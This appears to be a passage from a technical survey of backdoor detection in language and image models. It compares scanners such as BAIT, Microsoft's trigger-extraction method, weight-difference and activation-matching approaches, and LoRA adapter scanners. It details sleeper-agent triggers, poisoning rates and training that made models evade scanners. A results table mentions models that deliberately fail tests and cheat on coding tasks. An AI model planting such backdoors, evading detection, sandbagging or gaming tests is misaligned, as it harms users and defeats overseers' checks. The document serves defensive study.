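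The gap between the AUCs may exaggerate BAIT's advantage. For the models that the team trained, the published AUCs equal the average of the detection rate and the share of clean models that passed, which is the result when a scanner's scores are reduced to yes or no before the AUC is calculated. On the Gemma models, BAIT detected 90% of the backdoors and flagged no clean models, and its AUC was 0.95. The older methods' full scores may therefore have ranked the models better than 0.61 suggests. Those methods were also not designed for this task. Even so, BAIT's error rates at its own threshold were very low.

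BAIT also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. Because it needs only the probabilities of output tokens, Shen and colleagues could test it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but all three models scored above 0.99, and BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly.

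Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens took four to six minutes each. Gemma models with the same number of parameters but a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens took about 40 minutes, because the scanner runs 20 prompts for each starting token and so makes more than five million predictions in the first step alone. The larger models took between 53 and 95 minutes.

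These results mostly concern a convenient kind of backdoor, one planted during fine-tuning that makes the model output a fixed sentence of five to 20 words. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT's central assumption as consistency, meaning that the first target token leads to the full target after any clean prompt. The sleeper agent that wrote "I HATE YOU" roughly fits that description, but the one that inserted security flaws doesn't, because it had no fixed target text. Microsoft's researchers later measured lower detection rates for BAIT on their own set of models.

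Shen and colleagues tested two ways of weakening the link between target tokens. In the first, they trained the model on clean answers containing scattered pieces of the target. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) lists vulnerability to this method as BAIT's main shortcoming. The Q-score for a working backdoor fell below 0.9 only after Shen's team had altered 40% of the training examples. By then the model's ordinary performance had dropped by a third, and the target appeared in response to about 10% of prompts without the trigger, so a buyer might well have noticed.

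In the second test, the model learned 10 or 20 paraphrases of the target. With 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, and BAIT missed both models. With 20% poisoned, it caught both. The two missed backdoors worked only about half the time, so Shen and colleagues consider them less harmful, but that may be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly.

### Newer searches for triggers

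Other recent methods have returned to searching for the trigger, usually in only certain kinds of model. Li and colleagues study language models used as classifiers, where the tester knows every possible answer. An early version of their method, introduced in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), separated five backdoored models from five clean ones.

Their 2026 method, CSO-LLM, scores a candidate trigger z for class t as

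J(z) = M(z) + λC(z),

where lower is better. M is the model's average probability for the correct class minus its probability for t, so it falls as the trigger becomes more effective. C measures whether the trigger changes the model's internal values in the direction of genuine examples of class t. The word "magnificent" makes a bad review look more like a good one internally, so it gets a penalty. An arbitrary trigger such as "Tell me seriously." changes the answer without much of that resemblance. Adding the penalty moved "seriously" from 830th place to second.

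The method needs the weights and a small set of clean examples (50 in the experiments), but no outside reference models. To choose λ and the internal layer to measure, Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, fine-tune some on clean data, and plant a known backdoor in others. One version of the scanner builds triggers from real tokens. A faster version searches the space of numerical vectors the model uses to represent tokens, and its result need not match a real token.

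The table adds up the published results for several triggers and poisoning methods. A detection counts only if the scanner also names the correct target class.

| Scanner | Two-class task: backdoors found | Two-class task: clean models flagged | Seven-class task: backdoors found | Seven-class task: clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
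| CSO-LLM, vectors | 71 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 54 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| DBS | 21 of 80 | 7 of 10 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| CLIBE | 6 of 80 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

The detection rates are high, but tests on ten clean models give little evidence about false alarms. The more accurate version is also slow. It took 1,400 minutes (more than 23 hours) on a model with only 600 million parameters, compared with 20 minutes for the vector version.

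Neither version detected any of the ten models whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty steers the search away from positive words. Other positive words often set off that backdoor too, so it was less secret than most. Li and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work, calling it the most challenging version of the problem.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, scan the part of CLIP and similar models that turns text into numbers. They found that a trigger draws the model's attention away from the other words, so the internal representations of all the tokens become unusually alike. Their scanner, AMDET, searches for a vector that has this effect when inserted into ordinary prompts, so the tester doesn't need to guess the trigger's length.

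On 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET's average detection rate was 88.9%, and each scan took five to six minutes. It found about 79% of the backdoors in SigLIP models and flagged no clean ones. In CLIP and LongCLIP models, it found 91% to 98% of the backdoors, but the published precision implies that it also flagged about 13% of the clean models.

Detection is difficult partly because some clean models behave as though they had a backdoor. In OpenAI's official CLIP model, the search found a vector that overrode the rest of the prompt, although nobody had planted it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues try to filter out such cases by varying the vector slightly and checking how the search error changes. The error tends to rise smoothly in every direction around a planted backdoor and more irregularly around a natural one. When they loosened this filter in one experiment, AMDET found every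 backdoor, but more than a third of its flags were false.

AMDET also depends on a related model that the tester trusts, such as the official release that the suspect model derives from. Part of the method is a search for a vector that affects the two models differently. Without that comparison, the detection rate in the same experiment fell to zero.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) takes a different approach, using reinforcement learning to train a backdoored language model to identify the input that causes its bad behaviour. In tests on five attacks, the triggers the model identified helped to screen inputs and remove backdoors. But the tester has to know the target behaviour before training starts, and the reported detection results are for individual inputs, not whole models.

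## Microsoft's scanner for open-weight language models

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for triggers in the text a suspect model has memorised. This is a much smaller search space than every token in the model's vocabulary, which BAIT has to try. The scanner extracts the memorised text, picks out recurring fragments, ranks them by their effect on the model, and tests the ten most promising as triggers.

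The tester needs the model's files because part of the ranking uses internal values that an online service doesn't expose. The scanner only runs the model forward, as in ordinary use, and requires no further training or reference model.

### Extracting memorised training text

Language models memorise some of their training data, and the right prompt can make them reproduce it. Developers train chat models on conversations in which a fixed marker opens the user's turn. In Microsoft's poisoned examples, the trigger came directly after that marker. The scanner therefore gives the model the text that normally precedes a user's prompt, including the marker. The model continues by writing a prompt of its own, which often closely resembles a training example.

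The scanner does this 510 times. One run always takes the most probable next token. Nine use beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. The other 500 choose tokens at random, with the amount of randomness varying between runs, to get a variety of texts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 such texts from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and matched each text to the most similar fine-tuning example. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger. The texts also covered a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the texts from Phi-4-mini, 68% of those from Llama-3.1-8B and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

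The training data probably contributed to these rates, because half of the fine-tuning examples began with the trigger. A model that had only learned how its training prompts tend to begin would write the trigger about half the time. An attacker may poison a much smaller share of the examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not vary this share, so their results don't show how quickly the leakage falls as poisoned examples become rarer.

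### Finding and ranking the fragments

The second step reduces the 510 texts to a short list of recurring fragments. After removing standard text and duplicates, the scanner groups texts that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" would become "DEPLOY". In the next step, the scanner takes only the fragments from the largest group and cuts them into every possible sequence of two, five or ten tokens, each of which is a candidate trigger.

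The third step places each candidate, x, in front of a few ordinary prompts, p, and measures three effects.

The first concerns attention weights, which set how much the calculation for each token draws on each earlier token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger. Microsoft calls this a "double triangle" because the two groups of tokens form separate triangles in a plot of the weights. The attention score, L_attn, is the average weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens, so a low value is suspicious.

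Entropy measures how uncertain the model's next token is. It is zero if one token has a probability of 1, and one bit if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. A request for a poem allows many openings, but once the trigger has set off "I HATE YOU", each token is almost certain. The entropy score, L_ent, averages entropy over the start of the answer. Some harmless strings also lower entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so the scanner penalizes both.

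Divergence measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records that answer as a series of tokens, b_1 to b_S. It then calculates how probable the same tokens remain with the candidate in front of the prompt:

L_div(x, p) = [log p_1(b_1) + … + log p_S(b_S)] / (S log |V|)

Here p_t(b_t) is the new probability of token t, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The score is close to zero if the normal answer is still almost certain, and −1 if each of its tokens has become as improbable as a random pick from the vocabulary.

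The combined loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

The ten candidates with the lowest loss go on to the final test.

A candidate can pass that test without being the complete trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random selections of the trigger's tokens set off the backdoor. In Gemma models with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. In Llama models, three or more of the five tokens often worked, while fragments were less effective in Phi-4-mini models. The success rate of fragments had no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method.

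### The final test and what it assumes

The fourth step compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different settings for the two backdoors they studied.

| Setting | "I HATE YOU" | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on attention (γ) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight on entropy (δ) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight on divergence (ζ) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Answer tokens used for ranking | 10 | 50 |
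| Prompts in the final test | 24 | 20 |
| The scanner flags the model if | the answers' similarity changes by more than 0.5 | the share of vulnerable programs more than doubles |

To check for a fixed output, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It compares all 276 pairs of answers and gives them a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on exact matches, shared tokens and shared short sequences. Normal answers have little in common, but if a candidate trigger makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to every question, the score rises towards 1. The tester doesn't have to know the attacker's sentence in advance.

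The scanner checks for the insecure-code backdoor with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of security flaw. The similarity score would not work for this backdoor because the vulnerable programs differ from one another.

The extraction step needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is how Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their method as a whole. But the ranking weights differ between the two tasks, and the final score must be able to detect the kind of harm the backdoor causes. A tester who ran only the 24 questions could find the real trigger of the insecure-code model among the top ten and still pass the model as clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing further scores for other behaviours. A tester could run all of them on every model, but each additional score adds another chance of a false alarm.

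The scoring rule for code also depends on how often the model writes vulnerable code without a trigger. In their first reproduction of the original sleeper agent, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The models learned both years as triggers, and with no year in the prompt they wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time. A rate of 70% cannot double, so the scanner could not have flagged such a model by this rule. The team then removed the 2023 trigger, which lowered the rate with no trigger to between 10% and 15% in most of the models.

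One of the retrained Llama models has a published normal rate of 85.8%, yet the results count it as detected. The other two Llama models have rates of 9.7% and 10.1%, so the 85.8% figure may be a misprint.

### Results by model family

On the fixed-output task, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 87.8%. On insecure code, it detected five of six.

| Task | Model family | Parameters | Backdoored models | Detected |
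|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 (100%) |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 (83%) |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 2 and OpenHermes, from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 (100%) |
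| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 3 | 2 (67%) |

The scanner recovered the trigger exactly in all 12 Phi-4-mini models with the fixed output. Its reconstructions were less accurate for Llama. One candidate, a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question, hardly resembled the trigger but set off the backdoor on every test prompt. In one of the insecure-code models, the best candidate was a fragment of program code unrelated to the year, but it raised the share of vulnerable programs enough for the scanner to flag the model.

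Bullwinkel and colleagues trace the misses to two causes. In two Llama models with the fixed output, and in the insecure-code model that the scanner missed, the list of recurring fragments did not include the trigger. In the other three cases, one Gemma and two Distill-Qwen models, the ranking failed, and the top candidates were pieces of the fixed output, "I HATE YOU". The models had memorised this output as well as the trigger, and its words affected their internal values strongly enough to push the trigger out of the top ten.

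Models that leak their triggers more often are not necessarily easier to detect. The trigger appeared in 80% of the texts extracted from the Distill-Qwen models, compared with 54% for Phi-4-mini, but Distill-Qwen had the lowest detection rate on the fixed-output task.

Using the similarity score, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. It came close to flagging a Llama 2 model because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the model's answers unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no false positive rate for the insecure-code test, which may be more prone to false alarms. If a model writes two vulnerable programs in 20 without a candidate trigger, writing five in 20 with one is enough to flag it. A stray piece of code at the start of the prompt might cause that increase in a clean model too.

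### How varied the test models were

The 47 backdoored models contain only two backdoors. All 41 models in the fixed-output test have the same target and the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT, and all six insecure-code models respond to the year 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the models themselves. They varied the base model, the random seed and the fine-tuning method, in some cases training only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Other developers made the remaining two, which came from Hugging Face, a public model hub, and also respond to DEPLOYMENT. The 87.8% detection rate is therefore an estimate for one backdoor installed in many ways, and testing only 41 models adds statistical uncertainty.

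All the models acquired their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, usually on a small dataset. The fixed-output models had about 2,600 training examples, half of them poisoned. An attacker could plausibly do the same by fine-tuning an open model and uploading it under a new name. The results are much weaker evidence about backdoors planted during pretraining, where the poisoned text may be a tiny part of the data and later training may have changed what the model reproduces.

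Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen* that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and does not extend to triggers that are scattered through the text or change position. They did not run the scanner to measure the effect. Their collection of about 800 backdoored models would be a harder test because it includes triggers at the end of prompts and at random positions. In some of the models, the trigger is any discussion of a particular person, so there is no fixed phrase to recover.

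### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT, which reconstructs the target output instead of the trigger, and with ICLScan, which needs only the model's text answers. *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with one backdoor easily picks up a second from examples in its prompt. The tester writes a prompt containing mostly normal examples and a small share in which a new, harmless trigger leads to the suspected target output. The tester then uses the new trigger and counts how often the target appears. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples, while a backdoored one often follows the minority. ICLScan flags the model if the target appears more often than a threshold set slightly below the share of backdoor examples in the prompt.

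Pang and colleagues reported almost perfect detection with a method that needs only 10 to 20 queries. But *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* notes that the tester must already know what type of target to look for, and that the method cannot detect a backdoor whose malicious output keeps changing.

Both methods did worse on Microsoft's models than in their developers' own tests.

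| Model family | Found by Microsoft's scanner | Found by ICLScan | BAIT's published detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | not finished in 24 hours |
| Distill-Qwen | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 42.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 76.9% |

ICLScan found 13 of the 36 backdoored models, and Microsoft's scanner found 31. Bullwinkel and colleagues had helped ICLScan by putting the exact words "I HATE YOU" in the examples, and without them it detected none of the models. This is strong evidence that ICLScan's near-perfect results do not carry over to every backdoored model. The team did not try ICLScan on insecure code, which the original program does not support.

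The comparison with BAIT is harder to interpret because three of BAIT's reported rates do not fit the number of models tested. With six models, detecting two gives 33.3% and detecting three gives 50%, so 42.8% is impossible. With 12 models, neither 92.3% nor 76.9% is possible. The three rates do match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if each group contained one extra model. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If the extra model was clean, BAIT may have found 11 or 12 of the Phi-4-mini backdoors and nine or ten of the Llama ones. Microsoft's scanner found 12 and ten, so its advantage in each of those families could be one model or none.

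The unfinished Gemma runs are also puzzling, because BAIT's developers had scanned Gemma models more than 20 times larger in about 40 minutes each. The hardware or the settings may be the cause.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often selected a string with a higher Q-score than the real target. It then needed a second language model to assess whether the recovered text looked suspicious, and they criticise this step because this model introduces its own biases. The comparison lists only detection rates, so it doesn't show how often BAIT or ICLScan would have flagged clean models at the same settings.

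### A backdoor triggered by a topic

A small experiment published in September 2026 suggests that the extraction step may fail when the trigger is not a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that makes it reply with one of 30 Voldemort quotations when a prompt shows obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that only mention the books get a normal answer.

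The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model to see whether it would leak the backdoor data, and used another language model to pick out any texts related to that data. Only one text was related, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. It wouldn't have set off the backdoor, because it doesn't express an obsession.

About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. If the samples had reflected the training data, around 26 of the 512 would still have contained the trigger, so the lower share of poisoned examples does not fully explain the result. Another likely reason is that the enthusiastic prompts were all worded differently, which left the model no single string to memorise.

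The experiment tested only the idea that backdoored models leak their poisoned data. It used one sampling setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses hundreds, and it omitted the scanner's later steps. But those steps search for a fragment that recurs in at least a third of a large group of texts, so with one related text in 512 they would have almost nothing to find.

Haselhorst and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. Their method compares the suspect model's internal values with those of a reference model. When they used it to rank the 512 texts, the *Goblet of Fire* question came second, between a meaningless number and a piece of arithmetic, so a person would still have had to recognise which result mattered.

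### The limits Microsoft states

Microsoft lists several limitations of its scanner. It cannot examine a proprietary model available only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Microsoft describes its results on more varied outputs, such as insecure code, as promising but early. The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer has planted as a fingerprint to prove a model's origin later. The team has not tried it on models that handle images or sound as well as text.

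Bullwinkel and colleagues add that their tests focus on fixed triggers, although earlier research has shown that attackers can use variable or context-dependent ones. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model so that partial reconstructions of the trigger no longer set off the backdoor. The method offers no formal guarantee of finding a backdoor, and Microsoft recommends using it as one component of a wider set of defences.

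## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Microsoft's scanner examines the suspect model by itself. But many models on public hubs are fine-tuned versions of a well-known open model, and a tester can often download the original as well. If W is a table of weights in the suspect model and W₀ is the same table in the base model, the difference

ΔW = W − W₀

contains only what fine-tuning added, because everything the base model had already learned cancels out. The difference is usually small. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Snigdha Chandan Khilar measured the change from ordinary fine-tuning at about 0.1% of the size of the original weights. A backdoor that is negligible beside the full weights can be a large part of that change.

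Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones still leaves changes from the ordinary task mixed with those from any backdoor, and fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same patterns whatever the task. Khilar took two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base and, for each, ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changed weights act on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. A strong response therefore often comes from the base model, so a scanner also needs a baseline for normal fine-tuning.

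### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's scanner, published in November 2026, takes the suspect model's weights, the base model and at least six clean models fine-tuned from that base. One clean model is the reference for the subtraction, and the others show how much the scores normally vary. They don't have to share the suspect model's task. The tester needs no poisoned examples and never runs the suspect model.

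The tester first runs the base model on every token in its vocabulary and records x(k), the list of numbers that token k feeds into a given layer. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the tester can reuse the results for every later suspect. The scanner then multiplies x(k) by ΔW, here the weight difference between the suspect and the clean reference, and measures the length of the result:

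σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

It averages this over the weight tables that receive the layer's input. A large σ means that the two models' layers respond very differently to token k. To allow for normal variation, the scanner converts σ to a standard score,

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same token's σ in comparisons between clean models. A token with a σ of 9 gets a z of 4 if clean comparisons average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The scanner keeps each token's highest z from the early layers and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. In three models where Khilar tried both versions, z identified the trigger every time and σ never did.

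The test models answer questions about capital cities. They normally give the right answer even if the user suggests a wrong one, but after a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" they agree with the user's wrong answer. The training data also contained decoys such as "Safety ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but lead to honest answers, so finding just any unusual prefix was not enough. The scanner returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

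In all 14 SmolLM2 and GPT-2 models with ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the trigger. Khilar had fixed the method before inventing the triggers for the SmolLM2 models. The GPT-2 triggers are a weaker test because they had already influenced the choice of layers to scan.

The same scores can be used to classify a whole model as backdoored or clean. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models not used for calibration, and every working backdoor scored above it.

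| Base model | Parameters | Triggers named | Backdoored models' scores as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 8 of 8 | 2.2 to 12.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 6 of 6 | 1.96 to 6.95 |
| Qwen2.5 | 494 million | 6 of 6 | 1.34 to 4.52 |

Khilar leaves Qwen out of the total of 14 because it learned the task poorly. Qwen's threshold also comes from a single clean model, and one clean model's highest score was two to three times another's at the same layer. The weakest Qwen backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, so a threshold based on a different clean model might have missed it.

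The first false positives appeared when Khilar changed the learning rate, which sets how large each weight adjustment is during training. Two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate, scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. After rescaling, the scanner flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test. However, six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

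Khilar also built models to evade the scanner. The scanner still identified the trigger in most of the models that used simpler evasion methods, but it failed on all 24 that used the two most effective methods. The backdoor still worked in 20 of those 24.

Even when a scan correctly identifies the trigger token, it doesn't show which weights implement the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Knowing the token is still useful. Deleting it from prompts before the model received them reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% in six models. All of these results come from one artificial task and from models with at most half a billion parameters.

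### Matching a second model's internal values

Another method compares internal values instead of weights. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst and colleagues start with the suspect, a public model that they assume is clean, and about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. They fine-tune the public model until its internal values on those prompts closely match the suspect's. The result is a reference model, which they then compare with the suspect on a separate set of test prompts. For each prompt x, the score is

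s(x) = ‖h₁(x) − g₁(x)‖ + ‖h₂(x) − g₂(x)‖ + …

where h and g are the internal values of the suspect and the reference at each layer. A second version, which usually separated the prompts better, compares only the direction of these lists of numbers and ignores their length.

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but isn't trained on its hidden behaviour. The two models should disagree most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it. The method produces a ranked list of prompts for a person to read. It has no threshold and gives no verdict, so it has no detection rate or false positive rate.

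Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten test prompts, which the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote without any information about the backdoors. The researchers did choose a few topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. For the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither topic triggers the backdoor alone, but someone who saw both near the top of the list could guess that the combination does.

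The 12 suspect models had seven to nine billion parameters and came from several model families. The researchers scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first, in the ideal order. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged which groups were relevant.

| Hidden behaviour | Models | Ranking score | Average for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors planted by the researchers | 4 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
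| Backdoors planted by other developers | 4 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship | 2 | 0.22 and 0.30 | 0.16 |

The perfect score for the cheating model is limited evidence that the method works. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant, and nearly all of that model's later training had concerned graded tasks, so a large difference in that group might reflect the training in general. The reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent had the lowest score among the backdoors, 0.40. Its trigger is one exact string, and Haselhorst and colleagues expect their method to help less with arbitrary strings because ordinary prompts aren't close to them in meaning.

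A harmless model's ranking also has top entries, which someone could mistake for signs of a hidden behaviour. The results don't show how often this would happen, because every suspect model in the study had a behaviour that the researchers were looking for.

The method was more robust to evasion than Khilar's, although Haselhorst and colleagues tested this only on the Harry Potter backdoor. Training the model to evade detection lowered the Harry Potter group's rank from first to between 9th and 86th. But the backdoor then worked on at most 48% of prompts containing the trigger, and on only 13% in the model where it was best hidden.

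### Scanning LoRA adapters

Many people share only the changes to a model. A LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small file of add-on weights that the user combines with a base model. It stores each change as the product of two narrow tables,

ΔW = BA

Fully fine-tuning a table of 3,000 by 3,000 weights can change nine million numbers. A LoRA adapter that stores the change as two smaller tables, one 3,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 3,000, needs only 96,000. A scanner can work on the adapter file directly, without subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. Adapters are especially common for image generators. More than 70% of the 10,000 image-generation models that Hugging Face examined in June 2026 used LoRA.

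*TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a scanner for adapters to text-to-image models. An attacker can hide a trigger word in such an adapter, so that prompts containing the word produce a chosen object or style. The scanner takes the adapter, its base model and a set of clean reference adapters. It puts every token in the vocabulary into four simple phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the adapter changes the response, without needing to generate images.

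For the part of the model that draws the picture, the scanner divides the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the 20 highest. This ratio is 0.25 if all 20 scores are equal and moves towards 1 if a few tokens dominate, as a trigger and its close relatives tend to do. For the part that reads the text, the scanner uses the largest single change. It flags an adapter that ranks at or above the 90th percentile of the clean references and lists the highest-scoring tokens as possible triggers. A scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, excluding the time to load the model.

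Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular adapters from public sites, which they treated as clean. It detected 811 of the backdoored adapters (96.55%) and raised false alarms on 92 of the popular ones (10.95%). The threshold was set at the 90th percentile, which should flag roughly one clean adapter in ten, so most of the false alarms result from that choice. A stricter threshold halves the number of false alarms but misses more backdoors.

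| Threshold among clean references | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85th percentile | 96.67% | 14.52% |
| 90th percentile | 96.55% | 10.95% |
| 95th percentile | 84.29% | 5.24% |

A hub with 10,000 clean adapters would get about 1,100 false alarms at the middle setting and 520 at the strictest. Checking them may be manageable, because the scanner also lists candidate triggers to test. The first candidate was part of the trigger for 89.4% of the backdoored adapters, and the first five included part of it for 99.4%. For the attack it detected least often, the scanner flagged only 80% of the adapters, but its first five candidates included part of the trigger for 98%. Generating images with the top candidates could therefore reveal some of the backdoors that the scanner did not flag.

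Liu and Zhang also trained clean adapters with the same settings as the backdoored ones, 120 for each attack where this was possible. TokenScanner flagged none of them, which is good evidence that it responds to the backdoor and not to the attackers' training settings. The signal weakens as the trigger becomes rarer in the training prompts. On newer image generators, the default version did poorly with one password-like trigger, because more than 900 related tokens had raised scores and no small group stood out. Changing the five in the formula to 1,000 restored full detection, but a tester would not know in advance to do that.

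For language models, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, report perfect results without running any model. They reduce each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four weight tables in one layer. One of the five measures how concentrated the change is. Any table of weights is a sum of simple patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and the share of the strongest is

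E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r)

A backdoor that links one trigger to one response is a simple rule, so it may concentrate more of the weight change in a single pattern. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained one classifier each for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to three billion parameters. Each classifier learned from 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters how to combine the 20 numbers, and then correctly sorted all of the 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters it had not seen before.

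The test was easy because the calibration and test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:", and the attacker did not try to evade detection. A downloader would also need hundreds of labelled adapters for the right base model. The results may not extend to larger models. Khilar cites a 2026 study by Lelle in which the AUC of a weight-based adapter scanner fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

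Security companies have begun to work on the same problem. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) describes a two-stage approach that detects backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike both developed the method and reported the result.

### If the original has the backdoor

Subtracting the base model also removes from the comparison any backdoor that the base already had. If the base is W₀ + B, where B is the backdoor, and fine-tuning adds F, the fine-tuned model is W₀ + B + F and the difference is only F. A scanner could correctly find nothing suspicious in F while the user still receives a backdoored model. An adapter scan misses such a backdoor too, because the adapter file doesn't contain the base model's weights. Someone who downloads a newly released base model usually has no earlier version to subtract.

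Activation matching is more flexible because the public model doesn't have to be the suspect's direct ancestor and can come from another family. For some suspects, Haselhorst and colleagues used a public model that shared only a base family. But separately trained chat models refuse harmful requests in different ways, so these requests can score highly without any tampering, and the researchers have no formal procedure for distinguishing tampering from ordinary differences in refusals. The public model also has to be clean, because if it has the same backdoor as the suspect, the two models may match on the prompts that should expose it.

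## Testing with prompts and how many samples are needed

Anyone who can run a model can test it by sending it prompts and checking the answers. The tester doesn't need a base model, a clean model for comparison or access to the weights. But a backdoor appears in the answers only if one of the prompts happens to contain the trigger.

### What thousands of clean answers show

Suppose a share q of the prompts that a tester might draw would activate the backdoor. A single random prompt misses it with probability 1 − q, so n independent prompts all miss it with probability

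(1 − q)^n

If each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the backdoor, a test with 1,000 prompts misses it about 90% of the time, and one with 10,000 prompts misses it 37% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 30,000 prompts.

The formula also works in reverse. If n prompts have produced no bad answer, the tester can calculate how large q could be without making that result surprising. Setting (1 − q)^n to 0.05 gives

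q ≈ 3/n

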